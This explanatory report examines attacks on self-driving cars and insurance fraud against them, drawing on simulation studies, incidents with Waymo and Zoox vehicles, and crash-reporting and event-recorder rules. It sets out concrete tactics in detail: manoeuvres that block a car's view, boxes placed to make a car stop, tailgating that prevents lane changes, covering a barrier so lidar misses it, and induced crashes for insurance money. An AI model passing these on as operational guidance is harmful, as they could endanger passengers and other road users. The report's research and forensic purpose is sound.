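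If the self-driving car stops in time, the driver behind it also needs 30 metres to stop. If she is following one second behind, she has only 20 metres and hits it.

The software can help the driver behind by braking no harder than it has to. If the attacker cuts in 20 metres ahead at the same speed, the self-driving car needs only 6 of those metres and can use the other 14 to stop more gently. The driver behind then needs a gap of 16 metres instead of 30. An attacker who cuts in very close leaves no room for gentler braking.

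### Manoeuvres that look innocent

A driver who slams on the brakes for no reason may be blamed for the crash that follows. Researchers have therefore used simulators to look for manoeuvres that make a self-driving car crash while the attacker appears to have done nothing wrong. *Generating Socially Acceptable Perturbations for Efficient Evaluation of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) describes a simulated driver trained by rewards. This driver gained points when the self-driving car was responsible for a crash, and lost points when the driver itself was responsible. The purpose was to find weaknesses in the driving software and improve it.

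Song, Ozmen and colleagues set stricter rules for the attacking car in *Discovering Adversarial Driving Maneuvers against Autonomous Vehicles*. It had to obey traffic signals, stay on the correct side of the road, keep a safe distance when following or changing lanes, and avoid hitting other vehicles. They tested the attack against Autoware and against openpilot, an open-source Level 2 driver-assistance program. A search program repeatedly adjusted the attacking car's steering, throttle and brakes to push the victim closer to breaking a safety rule.

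The victim broke a rule in 341 of 7,000 tests, or about 5%. Almost three-quarters of these failures ended in a collision, usually with a third vehicle. The researchers ran 1,000 tests for each task:

| Task | Software | Failures per 1,000 tests |
|---|---|---|
| Keep a safe distance from the car ahead | openpilot | 118 |
| Stay in lane | openpilot | 101 |
| Respond to a car cutting in | Autoware | 57 |
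| Respond to pedestrians, cyclists and other moving objects | Autoware | 29 |
| Respond to an oncoming vehicle in its path | Autoware | 22 |
| Respond to a stationary obstacle | Autoware | 14 |
| Stay out of restricted areas | Autoware | 0 |

In one successful manoeuvre, the attacker braked in front of a car running openpilot at 36 km/h and blocked its view of a bend for about a second. The attacker then sped up and turned away. Openpilot uses only a short history of camera frames, so it kept going straight, mounted the pavement and hit a wall. A human driver would probably have seen the bend earlier and remembered it.

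In another manoeuvre, the attacker began to cut in front of a car running Autoware as a feint, straightened up, and then steered around a stopped police car in the Autoware car's path. The Autoware car hit the police car, although it had stopped for the police car when the attacker wasn't there.

Song and colleagues sorted the successful attacks into 28 distinct manoeuvres. Thirteen blocked the victim's view, which they say extra sensors could prevent. A taxi with cameras and lidars on every side is therefore probably less exposed than a car running openpilot. Ten caused the software to mislabel an object, lose track of it or mispredict its path, and five exploited faults in planning. One of the planning faults was a bad default setting in Autoware. A braking parameter was set to zero, and the car no longer crashed when the researchers changed it to three.

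These manoeuvres would be harder to carry out on a road. When the researchers added random errors of up to 5% to the attacker's commands, to imitate a human driver, about a quarter of the attempts still worked. A patient attacker could keep trying, because a failed attempt would look like ordinary driving.

An attacker's success depends heavily on the target car's driving software. In *Multi-Agent Vulnerability Discovery for Autonomous Driving with Hazard Arbitration Reward* (2021), a single simulated attacker on a highway succeeded about 48% of the time against the most vulnerable of four driving programs and about 2% of the time against the most robust.

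An attacker might also cause a crash farther back in the traffic. In *D4+*, Ortiz Barbosa, Burbano and colleagues (2025) simulated a line of cars using adaptive cruise control, with the attacker in the lead. Their program searched for a sequence of braking and acceleration that would make two of the following cars collide while the attacker stayed a safe distance ahead. In earlier work they had restricted the attacker to braking alone, and then to fixed patterns such as stop-and-go. When the program could vary the attacker's braking and acceleration freely at every moment, it found manoeuvres the earlier searches had missed.

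### Harmless objects that stop a car

An attacker can also make a car stop by exploiting its caution. Wan, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Too Afraid to Drive*, searched the planning software in Apollo and Autoware for situations in which harmless objects or road users would make the car stop or abandon a manoeuvre. Sensor fusion and filters for phantoms don't help, because the objects are real and the sensors detect them correctly, but the car responds to them wrongly.

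Researchers found nine flaws. Seven could make a self-driving car stop permanently, one could keep it from reaching its destination in other ways, and one could cause an emergency stop.

Some of the flaws came from the safety margin the software keeps around obstacles. Apollo's margin was 0.4 metres on each side. If a box stood just outside each edge of a lane 2.7 metres wide, the software counted only 1.9 metres as usable (2.7 − 2 × 0.4). Apollo's default car is 2.11 metres wide, so the software treated the empty lane as blocked. Autoware's margin was 1.2 metres, so the boxes could stand more than 80 centimetres outside a lane of that width and still block the car. In a simulator, the car stopped about 10 metres short of two cardboard boxes and was still there half an hour later.

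Two bicycles parked beside the road could keep a car running Apollo waiting indefinitely at a four-way stop. The software waits for every vehicle that arrived first to leave, and it counted any bicycle within 5 metres of the centre of a lane as waiting in that lane.

A tailgater following within 8 metres could stop Apollo from changing lanes, even when the other lane was empty. Before a lane change, the software checked for nearby vehicles within 2.5 metres of the centre of the target lane. Where lanes are 3.55 metres wide, a car 2.11 metres wide in the middle of the victim's lane comes just inside that limit (3.55 − 2.11 ÷ 2 = 2.495). An attacker who kept following could make the victim miss every turn that required a lane change.

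Wan and colleagues also recorded real sensor data by driving a car past a cardboard box and a rubbish bin beside a marked lane in a car park. When they fed the data to Autoware, its output was to stop in every frame. A person was driving, so the software never controlled the car.

Only one of the nine flaws looked like a programming error. The others came from cautious settings or rules, which are harder to fix because a smaller safety margin also lets the car get closer to real hazards. The researchers suggest varying the margin with speed, since a slow car needs less room.

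A stopped car can cause a crash even if nobody hits it. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) describes how a routing error in October 2025 sent a Waymo onto a freeway it was not qualified to use. It stopped in the right-hand lane, just past an entrance ramp, where there was no shoulder. Four vehicles passed it safely, but just over two minutes after it stopped, an SUV driver trying to go around it hit a pickup truck, which crashed through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. No attacker was involved, but someone who made a robotaxi stop in such a spot would create the same hazard.

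### What has happened on real roads?

On January 30, 2020, a driver swerved in front of a Waymo van in Tempe, Arizona, and braked to a full stop on a 45 mph road, according to Waymo's account in Insurance Journal. The van hit the back of his car, and the van's driver went to hospital with minor injuries. The driver who braked had operated Waymo vehicles for a staffing firm until almost a year earlier. He first told police that a pedestrian had run into the road, The Daily Beast reported, but the video contradicted him and he admitted braking on purpose. Police arrested him on charges that included aggravated assault and criminal damage.

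A person was driving the van, as Waymo said and police told ABC15, though some headlines called this a self-driving car crash. Stumpf (2020), in *Former Waymo Contractor Charged with Targeting Self-Driving Vans with Brake Checks*, reports that the man also harassed a second manually driven van, whose driver avoided a crash. The incident therefore shows that a brake check can cause a human driver to crash, but not how Waymo's software would have responded.

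The last event mentioned in press coverage of the case is an arraignment scheduled for February 20, 2020, so it is unclear whether a court convicted him. Waymo said he had already faced misdemeanour charges over similar conduct in November 2019. The Associated Press (2020) cited a report that police in nearby Chandler had documented at least 21 cases involving Waymo vehicles. Much of the hostility Stumpf describes took other forms, such as throwing rocks at the vans.

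In 2024, Waymo sued a Tesla driver over a collision in the San Francisco area. Dodds (2024) reports in *Waymo sues alleged vandals who attacked its San Francisco robotaxis* that Waymo accused him of driving through a stop sign, accelerating into the back of one of its driverless cars and ramming it again when it tried to pull over. The company asked for about $46,000 in compensation and $137,000 in punitive damages. It also wanted him to delete an allegedly defamatory post that blamed the Waymo for the crash.

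The driver seems to have told a very different story online. In a post quoted in Jalopnik's *Waymo Is Suing 2 Alleged Vandals For Over $270,000 In Damages*, a user who appeared to be him wrote that the Waymo "brake checked me in an intersection" and that he didn't want a settlement. Damage to the back of the Waymo would fit either story, but a recording of both cars' speeds could show whether the Tesla accelerated or the Waymo braked hard. The driver had not responded to the lawsuit when Dodds reported on it in July 2024, and press coverage does not record how it ended.

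Understanding AI's review gives a broader picture. It covers 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 in which a driverless Waymo was involved and someone was injured or an airbag went off. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind:

| What the Waymo was doing | Crashes |
|---|---|
| Standing at a stop sign or traffic light | 24 |
| Moving | 13 |
| Yielding to a pedestrian or another vehicle | 6 |
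| Stopped to pick up or drop off a passenger | 4 |
| Standing in a line of stopped cars | 1 |

Most of these crashes show no sign that anyone provoked them, since half happened at a stop sign or traffic light, where other drivers should expect cars to stop. The review identifies two rear-end crashes that may have followed unnecessary braking. In one, the Waymo had stopped because it detected a possible emergency vehicle nearby, though there may not have been one.

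A Zoox crash in the same review shows how a third driver can set off a rear-end collision, though nothing suggests that this driver meant to. The Zoox was waiting to turn left and braked because a car in the oncoming turn lane accelerated abruptly. Another vehicle then hit the Zoox from behind, and the Zoox's test driver reported an injury.

None of the 78 Waymo crashes involved the Waymo running into the back of a car that had stopped in front of it, which is the kind of crash a brake check is meant to cause. This fits the arithmetic, but the review relies on Waymo's own descriptions, leaves out minor collisions, and can't show how many drivers tried to cause such a crash and failed.

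In the one apparently deliberate case, an SUV cut in front of a Waymo, which stopped without hitting it. The SUV then reversed into the Waymo twice. The review gives no motive, and an insurance claim is only one possibility.

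## How would insurance fraud against a self-driving car work, and has it happened?

The people who have deliberately hit Waymo's cars or braked in front of them seem to have acted out of anger or for reasons nobody has established. Criminals already provoke crashes with thousands of human drivers to collect insurance money, but the press does not seem to have reported a proven case involving a driverless car. Anyone judging the risk therefore has to reason mainly from frauds against human drivers.

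### Staged, induced and fabricated crashes

British insurers call these schemes "crash for cash". Their trade association, the ABI, distinguishes three kinds:

- In a staged crash, fraudsters crash their own vehicles together, or damage them to look as if they had.
- In an induced crash, they provoke a real collision with an innocent driver, who then appears to be at fault.
- In a fabricated crash, they claim for a collision that never took place.

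Fraudsters on mopeds have become a particular problem in Britain. They targeted over 4,000 people between June 2021 and July 2024, according to the City of London Police, and the resulting claims came to an estimated £70 million. That is about £17,500 per person targeted, although the figure counts what the fraudsters claimed, not what insurers paid. Organised gangs are often responsible, and they add fake or exaggerated bills for storing and replacing the damaged moped. Some also try to frighten the other driver into handing over cash at the scene.

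An induced crash pays because insurers normally presume that a driver who hits another car from behind was too close or not paying attention. Drivers are supposed to leave enough room to stop. The rear driver can rebut the presumption by showing that the car in front braked for no reason, but without video she may have only her word for it. The fraudster also has real damage to show, and the innocent driver may believe she caused it.

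The closest human-driven parallel to robotaxi fraud is a staged crash with a ride-hail car in California. Four people pleaded no contest to insurance fraud and assault charges over the crash, according to the California Department of Insurance's *Multiple individuals convicted on felony charges for orchestrating auto-fraud collision* (2025). State officials said the aim was to collect a payout by claiming against the ride-hail driver, according to ArcaMax, a news syndication site. The crash was first reported to the highway patrol as a hit-and-run. Officers referred the case to a fraud task force after the driver told them it might have been a set-up.

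### What changes when nobody is driving?

A driverless taxi is easy to stop. Griffith's *Trapped! Inside a self-driving car during an anti-robot attack* describes a man in San Francisco who punched a Waymo's windows and threatened its three passengers for about six minutes. The car would not drive off while he stood close to it, and Waymo's support staff would not manually direct it away. This was harassment unrelated to insurance, but a fraudster could rely on the same caution.

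The best-known version of the fraud, in which the victim is induced to run into the fraudster, works less well against a robotaxi than against a human driver because the robotaxi reacts in a fraction of a second. Its caution also makes it more likely to be the car in front in a rear-end crash. A fraudster who runs into the back of it is presumed to be at fault, and would have to persuade an insurer that the taxi braked without cause.

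The accomplice in the hidden-barrier example has the same difficulty. If he ran into the car ahead, he looks like another driver who followed too closely. To be paid, he would need to show that the taxi's collision with the barrier caused his own. The taxi's rear cameras might not record how hard he hit, because the innocent driver's car would block their view.

Robotaxis would appeal to fraudsters because they are well insured. In the United States, 38 states have rules on liability cover for autonomous vehicles, with minimums from $750,000 in Arkansas to $5 million in California, according to PYMNTS's *Insurers Price Robots by the Day, Robotaxis by the Mile* (2026). Private drivers often carry far less, which limits what a claimant can collect from them. Allianz Partners will provide both fleet and product liability insurance for Waymo's launches in London and Munich, so a claimant there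 may not have to work out whether to blame how the company ran the car or how it built it. *The advent of autonomous vehicles may increase fraud risk* (2024), by Kennedys, a law firm that acts for insurers, suggests that fraudsters may pick commercial vehicles because they are likely to have insurance.

A large company may also prefer to settle a small claim rather than pay lawyers and disclose details of its software in court. But a company that expects thousands of claims has a reason to fight the doubtful ones, because paying them would attract more.

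Whether a bigger payout makes the fraud worthwhile depends on how often it fails. If a successful claim brings in S, and a failed one costs the fraudster F in penalties, repairs and injuries, he breaks even when his chance of success is:

F ÷ (S + F)

Suppose a failed attempt costs a fraudster £40,000, an invented figure, and a success brings in £17,500, the average moped claim. He has to succeed 70% of the time to break even. If a robotaxi company paid twice as much, he would need to succeed only 53% of the time, but he would still lose money if its cameras exposed half of all attempts. A fraudster who thinks he won't get caught will put the cost of failure much lower than £40,000.

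The self-driving car's cameras are the strongest reason not to attempt this kind of fraud. After a brake check, there is video from several angles and a record of both cars' speeds, so the case doesn't come down to one driver's word against another's. Video already helps to expose frauds on human drivers. The Palm Beach County Sheriff's Office's *Busted for Staging a Crash and Submitting a Fraudulent Insurance Claim* describes a crash in Florida in February 2026. Investigators concluded from video and interviews that a driver had hit another car on purpose. He had claimed for damage and injuries from his insurer, State Farm.

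Fabricating a crash should be harder still. According to Waymo's *What to do after a collision*, a car that detects a collision notifies the company's support staff, who review and confirm it. Someone who invented a collision with a Waymo would have to explain why the company had no record of it. However, very light contact might go undetected, and a fraudster could claim a fake injury after a real bump.

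Automation removes one safeguard, the driver's suspicion. The ABI advises drivers to notice whether the other driver seems too calm, has already written down their insurance details, or complains of injuries that don't match the impact. In the California ride-hail case, the driver's doubts led to the fraud investigation. Demanding cash at the scene from an empty taxi would be pointless, but there is also no one aboard to notice these warning signs. A remote worker or claims handler has to find them in the recordings, and may never look if the claim is small.

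A fraudster can also repeat a successful crash more easily against a fleet, whose cars share the same weaknesses, than against human drivers, who each react a little differently. But a robotaxi company receives every claim against its fleet, so it would have a good chance of noticing the same manoeuvre or the same names twice, and it could then change the software on every car. Human victims usually have different insurers, so investigators have to connect their claims. In May 2026, prosecutors in San Bernardino County charged four people over a suspected group of staged collisions, one of them involving an innocent driver, and the California Department of Insurance (2026) appealed for other possible victims to come forward.

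### Blaming the software

An owner who crashes a self-driving car through carelessness can falsely claim that it steered or accelerated by itself, a fraud that needs no second vehicle. If an insurer or a court believes the claim, the owner may avoid liability and a higher premium, and perhaps win compensation from the manufacturer. Caranante (2026), in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Be Used to Stage Accidents?*, lists false malfunction claims among the likely schemes and says they would be hard to disprove when investigators cannot easily obtain the car's software logs or sensor data.

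The rewards for blaming the software may be growing. Clyde & Co's *Latest Verdict Against Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturer Will Embolden Plaintiffs with Similar Claims* (2025) predicts that more people will sue. Most of these plaintiffs will be honest, and a manufacturer that suspects fraud whenever an owner complains will miss real defects. A false claim gains less when the car has a Level 2 system, because the driver may share the blame even if the software did fail.

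With a Level 3 car, the dispute may be over who was driving. Kennedys' article describes how a driver whose negligence has already made a crash almost certain might time a handover so that the car crashes in automated mode. The record would then show that the software was driving at impact, which is true but misleading.

A manufacturer has the opposite incentive, because if its system gives up control just before impact, the company can say that a human was driving. Neither side's account is strong evidence without a record of the seconds before the crash, including the speed, the warnings and the driver's response. US crash-reporting rules cover crashes in which the system was active near the time of impact, so switching off at the last moment doesn't take the crash out of the federal data.

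Disputes of this kind should be rare for now, because carmakers are withdrawing Level 3 systems and passengers in Level 4 taxis have no controls to take over. Some insurers are also acquiring the data that would settle such disputes. PYMNTS reports that Lemonade charges Tesla drivers about 50% less per mile when Tesla's Full Self-Driving software is on. To do this, Lemonade must know when the software was on, so it could use its billing data to expose an owner who lied about this after a crash.

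Kennedys' article also covers more technical frauds. Fraudsters might alter a car's stored data to fake a crash between several vehicles, or hide their modifications to the driving system. Dishonest suppliers might sell counterfeit sensors, which would make it harder to work out whose part had failed. These schemes require far more skill than braking in front of someone, and the article gives no example of anyone carrying them out.

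### Has anyone done it?

Caranante, who writes for the investigation firm Ethos, said in March 2026 that large-scale fraud involving autonomous vehicles "has not appeared yet". Her statement is somewhat more credible because Ethos sells investigations to insurers and would gain from a new kind of fraud, but it doesn't rule out small or isolated cases. She also cites $308.6 billion a year for insurance fraud in the United States, but that total covers insurance fraud generally and can't be used to estimate fraud involving driverless cars.

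Academic researchers mention fraud as a reason to worry without giving an example. Kaiser reports that the University at Buffalo team that hid a car from radar listed fraud as a possible motive, along with rivalry between self-driving companies and a wish to hurt somebody. These motives explain why the team studied the attack, but they aren't evidence that criminals have tried it.

The known road incidents do not include a confirmed case of insurance fraud. Engadget's *Ex-Waymo driver arrested* (2020) reports that the man who brake-checked a manually driven Waymo van in Tempe was a former contractor whom the company called "disgruntled", and the coverage mentions no insurance claim. The SUV driver who reversed into a Waymo twice had no obvious way to profit, since the taxi was recording and had already stopped.

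In a case that comes closer to fraud, a Zoox taxi ran into the door of a car, and the car's driver claimed that it had also hit his hand. Zoox told regulators that its camera footage clearly showed no contact with him, according to Understanding AI. The driver may have been lying or mistaken, or the company may have misread its own video. No court or insurer is known to have settled the dispute, so this is not an established case of fraud. It does show how quickly a company can answer an injury claim with footage that the claimant doesn't have.

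Fraud is hard to detect in federal crash reports because they consist mainly of the company's short description of the crash. The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* reproduces one from Atlanta in September 2026. A car hit a stationary Waymo from behind at a red light, and a passenger in the Waymo "alleged moderate injury". Nothing in the report suggests that anyone provoked the crash or invented the injury, but the report would probably look much the same if someone had.

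China has large driverless fleets too. Baidu announced in February 2026 that its Apollo Go service had driven more than 118 million driverless miles. But the government publishes no crash data, and Steven Shladover, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told Understanding AI that censors remove public posts about self-driving car crashes. The lack of reported fraud there is therefore weak evidence that none has occurred.

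The car-insurance fraud that Chinese authorities publicise is of an older kind. The Internet Info Agency (2026) describes repair shops that offer owners free repairs or cash, then use their cars to fake accidents and claim on the insurance. An unusual collision with a robotaxi is also not necessarily fraud. In ABC News' *A driverless car hits a person crossing against the light in China*, Baidu said that one of its taxis in Wuhan had made minor contact with a pedestrian, and that a hospital found no obvious external injuries. Many people online sided with the company because the pedestrian had reportedly crossed against the light, but the report contains no accusation that the pedestrian meant to be hit.

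Court files and insurers' records may hold cases that no journalist has noticed. An insurer that detects a false claim often refuses to pay, and a company that settles one has no reason to publicize it. The public evidence supports only the conclusion that this fraud is either rare or mostly invisible so far.

### Could claims data reveal it?

The best public figures on insurance claims come from a study by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re. It covered 25.3 million driverless miles, during which other people made nine property-damage claims and two injury claims against Waymo. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) gives these as reductions of 88% and 92% compared with human drivers in the same areas. At the human rate, the same distance would have produced about 75 property claims and 25 injury claims. Waymo (2024)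 reports reductions of 86% and 90% compared with newer cars that have driver-assistance features.

Even if both injury claims had been fraudulent, successful injury fraud would have been very uncommon over those miles. But the study is old for this industry. Auto.cz's *Waymo hlásí o 82 % méně nehod se zraněním* reports that Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a driver by June 2026, so the claims data cover less than a tenth of the total. Fraudsters also had less reason to learn about robotaxis when there were fewer of them.

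Reported crashes are far more common than claims, as Jang's figures show:

| | Miles covered | Number | Per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes reported to regulators | 116 million | 648 | 5.6 |
| Property-damage claims | 25.3 million | 9 | 0.36 |
| Injury claims | 25.3 million | 2 | 0.08 |

The crashes date from June 2025 to April 2026, after the period of the claims study, so the rows are only roughly comparable. Much of the gap is due to reporting rules rather than fraud, because companies must report crashes whoever caused them, including bumps that a human driver would forget about. Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US body funded by insurers, judged that a reasonable person would have told the police about only 22% of 736 reported crashes, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*.

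A large number of light collisions creates opportunities for fraud, because exaggerating a real collision is easier than inventing one. The Tucson.com article *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* reports that in 43% of Waymo's collisions, the impact changed the car's speed by less than one mile per hour. If serious injury claims began to follow such impacts, an insurer would have good reason to investigate. But the small change in speed alone wouldn't prove that a claimant was lying, because some people are more fragile than others.

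Claim totals would be much less useful for spotting fraud. At the rate in the Swiss Re study, 271.3 million miles would produce about 21 injury claims. Ten false claims would raise the rate by almost half, but so might a new city, a new software version or a move onto freeways. Jang's crash rates vary from 2.9 per million miles in Phoenix to 10.2 in Austin, a bigger difference than most gangs could make, and nobody attributes it to fraud.

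Raw crash counts are even harder to interpret. Waymo reported 69 crashes in Los Angeles County in 2024, 219 in 2025 and 186 in 2026 by early October, according to the Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026), but it was also putting more taxis on the road throughout that period. The Waymo was standing still in 82 of the 2026 crashes, which either inattentive or dishonest drivers could have caused.

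An earlier version of the Swiss Re study counted only claims that had ended in a liability payment or were likely to, and treated payment as a sign that Waymo was at least partly responsible. It therefore left out any fraud that the insurer exposed, and counted any successful fraud as a crash the robotaxi helped to cause. The figures also leave out frauds in which someone else's insurer pays, such as when a robotaxi passenger exaggerates an injury after another driver hits the taxi.

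To find fraud, an insurer would need individual claim files that name the claimants, doctors and repair shops and record the force of each impact. It could then look for names that recur and injuries that don't fit the collision. Insurers don't yet have enough data even for ordinary pricing. A US association of mutual insurers said in July that insurers still needed credible figures on the frequency, size and causes of losses from automated cars (Washington, 2026, *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments*). Outsiders can't calculate a crash rate for most of Waymo's competitors, because the companies don't have to disclose how many miles their cars drive without a human.

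## Can investigators tell an attack from a malfunction?

Investigators can often recognise an attack if they have the car's sensor data from the seconds before the crash. Without that data, most attacks look like an ordinary failure to brake. The manufacturer or the operator usually holds the data, and either may benefit from blaming an attacker.

### What a crash leaves behind

A car's event data recorder saves a few seconds of driving data when a crash triggers it. US federal rules require it to save the car's speed, the position of the accelerator and whether the brakes were on. Manufacturers don't have to install a recorder, but 99.5% of light vehicles from model year 2021 have one that meets the rules, according to NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2025).

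The recorder currently has to cover five seconds, with two readings a second. In December 2024, NHTSA decided to require 20 seconds with ten readings a second. It later proposed delaying the start of the change by a year, to September 2028, and phasing it in until 2031.

In the hidden-barrier example, the taxi covers 100 metres in five seconds. If it never detected the barrier, its recorder would show a steady 45 mph and no braking. It would show the same if a lidar had failed, or if the software had ignored a barrier that the sensors detected. The federal rules don't require lidar or camera data, which investigators need to distinguish these explanations.

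California requires much more of driverless fleets. *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, a set of rules that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted in April 2026, requires each car to have a separate recorder that saves sensor data for at least the 30 seconds before a collision. The data must be read-only, and the company must preserve it for three years. The rules don't make clear whether the recorder has to keep every lidar point or only data that software has already filtered.

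| Record | Contents | How long it must last | Who can get it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event data recorder | Speed, accelerator and brakes | No set period, but it survives a loss of power | The car's owner or lessee; others with consent or a court order |
| California sensor recorder | Sensor data from the last 30 seconds or more | Three years | The manufacturer; the DMV on demand; others through a court |
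| Remote-support logs | The car's location and status, and contact with staff | The three-year rule doesn't cover them | The company; the DMV on demand; others through a court |
| Video from other cars and buildings | Whatever their cameras captured | The owner decides | The owner; police and courts |

An injured person's expert can read an event data recorder without the manufacturer's help, because carmakers must ensure that a download tool is on sale. The California sensor recorder has no such requirement. The DMV can demand camera footage marked with the objects the software was tracking, along with the steering and braking commands it issued, but an injured person normally has to sue and ask the court to order disclosure. The parties may then dispute what must be disclosed, as they did in Benavides v. Tesla, a case about a fatal Autopilot crash. New EU rules let courts presume a defect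 when a company withholds evidence.

Investigators also need to know whether software was driving, but a yes-or-no answer can be misleading, as a Waymo crash in Los Angeles on January 25, 2026 shows. The car had pulled over because it detected too little room to pass some vegetation. The test driver took control by pressing the accelerator, steered back into the lane and hit a parked car, then kept accelerating and hit three more. On the California DMV's form, *Report of Traffic Collision Involving an Autonomous Vehicle* (2020), Waymo ticked "Conventional Mode", which was correct at the moment of impact. But federal reporting rules count the automation as engaged if it was on at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash, or if someone tried to switch it on.

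### Traces in the sensor data

A false object that an attacker injects with a laser often contradicts the rest of the scene. A real car blocks the lidar's view of the road directly behind it, leaving a shadow in the point cloud. If the lidar recorded both a "car" and the road in that area, the car wasn't there. The false object may also move between scans in a way no vehicle could. Bouferroum and colleagues report that existing defences look for such contradictions, and investigators could run similar checks on a recording.

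A laser that hides an obstacle may leave less evidence. In the attack that Cao and colleagues tested in 2022, the false echoes appeared so close to the sensor that software filtered them out. Investigators would find a cluster of strong echoes where nothing could have been if the recorder saved data before this filter, but only a gap if it saved data afterward.

Echoes from a mirror pass checks on timing and pulse fingerprints, but investigators can work out the mirror's plane from the positions of the real object and its phantom. A flat mirror's image lies as far behind the mirror as the object stands in front of it, so the plane must have crossed the line between the two at its midpoint and at right angles. If a parked van produced a phantom van 8 metres away, the plane was 4 metres from each.

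Investigators could repeat the calculation for several scans. A fixed mirror would give the same plane each time, even if it reflected the moving taxi itself, but there is no reason to expect this from a software fault. The police would then know where to look for marks on the ground or a camera with a view of the spot. Bouferroum and colleagues use the same geometry to filter phantoms in their MirrorGuard program, not to investigate crashes, so it isn't yet known how accurately it would locate a mirror that has been removed. A reflection doesn't prove an attack, since a shop window or a polished lorry can produce one. It becomes suspicious if nothing shiny normally stands there.

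An absorbing cover is the hardest to identify because it leaves only missing data, as do a dirty lens, a failed laser and an obstacle that happens to be very dark. Changes in the gap's size as the car moves can rule out some of these. A cover two metres wide spans about 2 degrees of the lidar's view from 50 metres away and about 11 degrees from 10 metres, so its gap grows as the car approaches. Dirt on the lens blocks the same part of the view throughout. If several lidars on the car have a gap at the same place on the road, a fault in one of them is unlikely to be the cause.

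This can show that something beside the road absorbed the light, but not why it was there. Intent is similarly hard to prove when an attacker uses another car to cut in and brake. Video shows what the driver did, so the dispute is over whether they meant to cause a crash.

### Who could prove what happened at the barrier?

Suppose the police reach the hidden barrier 15 minutes after the crash and find bare concrete. The attacker's accomplice, who was in the third car, has had time to pull off the cover. Scraps of it may be stuck to the taxi, but officers who assume the software failed have no reason to look for them. The taxi's cameras may have filmed the accomplice, but California's recorder rule protects only data from before the collision, so someone at the company would have to think to save the later footage.

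Thirty seconds of data covers the taxi's last 600 metres. That is enough to show what each sensor recorded of the barrier, but probably not the attacker putting up the cover. If another taxi in the fleet had passed earlier, its scans could show when the barrier disappeared from the lidar data. But the recorder rule wouldn't require the company to keep those scans, because that taxi had no collision.

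To prove an attack, the manufacturer has to show that someone covered the barrier to cause harm, and that the taxi would have avoided the barrier if it had been left bare. Earlier scans of the bare barrier would help with the second point, and camera images might show the cover. Intent is harder to prove, because roadworkers also wrap things in dark sheeting. The manufacturer would probably need a witness, video of the attacker, or evidence linking the accomplice to the cloth. Even then, the passenger could reply that a well-designed taxi would have avoided a covered barrier too.

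She has to show what was wrong with the car, but she doesn't have to identify the attacker. Her best evidence would be a recording showing that the camera or radar detected the barrier but the software kept driving. If no sensor detected it, she would need to show that a practical alternative design would have done better. Her experts might have to test the same model of lidar against similar cloth, without knowing exactly what the attacker used.

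If neither side can prove its account, the passenger will usually lose her claim that the design was defective, because she has the burden of proof. Some US courts let a jury infer a defect from an unexplained malfunction, but the claimant must first show that other causes are unlikely. A plausible story about an attacker can therefore hurt her case even if the manufacturer can't prove it. She may still be able to claim against the operator or an insurer without proving a defect. The manufacturer's position is much worse if it destroyed the recording on purpose, because a judge can tell the jury to assume the lost data was unfavourable to the manufacturer.

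### Is there a box for sabotage?

NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) requires US companies to report certain crashes involving self-driving cars or Level 2 driver assistance. It took effect in June 2025 and runs until April 2028. A company must report a crash within five days of learning of it if someone died or went to hospital, an airbag deployed, or a vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user. For self-driving cars, the same deadline applies if a vehicle needed towing.

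Companies must include less serious crashes of their self-driving cars in a monthly report if the damage is likely to exceed $1,000. Below that amount, they have to report a crash only if their car hit something or was the only vehicle involved. The data can therefore omit light bumps from behind, which suit exaggerated injury claims.

Because of the passenger's hospital visit, the barrier crash would have to be reported within five days. The deadline for such crashes used to be one day. NHTSA's *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026) explains that the agency's follow-up often didn't happen for several days, and that companies usually contact it directly about notable crashes. The agency also warns that valuable information could be lost without a report within five days, but in this case the cover could be gone long before then.

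The federal incident report form has no field for suspected deliberate interference. NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01 Incident Report* (2025) defines more than 130 fields from the previous version of the form, including the weather, the lighting and what the car hit, but none for interference. NHTSA has since shortened the form, and a more recent report, reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30270-13770* (2026), has no such field either. That report covers a crash in Beverly Hills in January 2026, when a speeding car hit a stationary Waymo. It records that three passengers weren't wearing seat belts, but not why the other driver was speeding.

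The barrier crash would appear in the database as a collision with an "Other Fixed Object". The company could describe a suspected attack in the narrative, a free-text field of up to 4,000 characters, but it could also ask NHTSA to keep that passage confidential. It might report the attack because an attack shifts some of the blame away from the company, and it might request confidentiality because a public description might teach others how to repeat the attack. Los Angeles Times reporters who reviewed Waymo's crash reports found locations and other details redacted.

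If evidence of the cover emerged later, the company would have to update its narrative, though that duty applies only to five-day reports. If a mirror caused a minor rear-end collision that went into a monthly report, the order wouldn't require a correction when someone found the mirror. A company also has to report alleged crashes and injuries, even if it hasn't verified them. It would therefore have to report the accomplice's claim from the start, but the form would have no separate field for its suspicion of him.

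California's old collision form, which Waymo filled in after the January crash, offered "vision obscurement", "obstruction on roadway" and "other", but had no option for sabotage. Since April 28, 2026, companies have instead sent the state the full federal report, using a new template, according to California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026). The state also adopted the federal reporting thresholds, but the federal form has no option for sabotage either. The DMV can fill the gap case by case by asking a company for everything that contributed to an incident, including after a credible report from the public, though this power is not much use for finding an attack unless someone already suspects one.

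### What can the crash data reveal?

The federal data is also hard to use for ordinary safety research. When the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) examined reports from 2021 to 2024, it removed hundreds of redundant records, then incidents in which the automation was off, the car wasn't on a public road or no real crash had happened. This eliminated about a quarter of the reported crashes, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). The institute's president, David Harkey, said the reporting system "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion".

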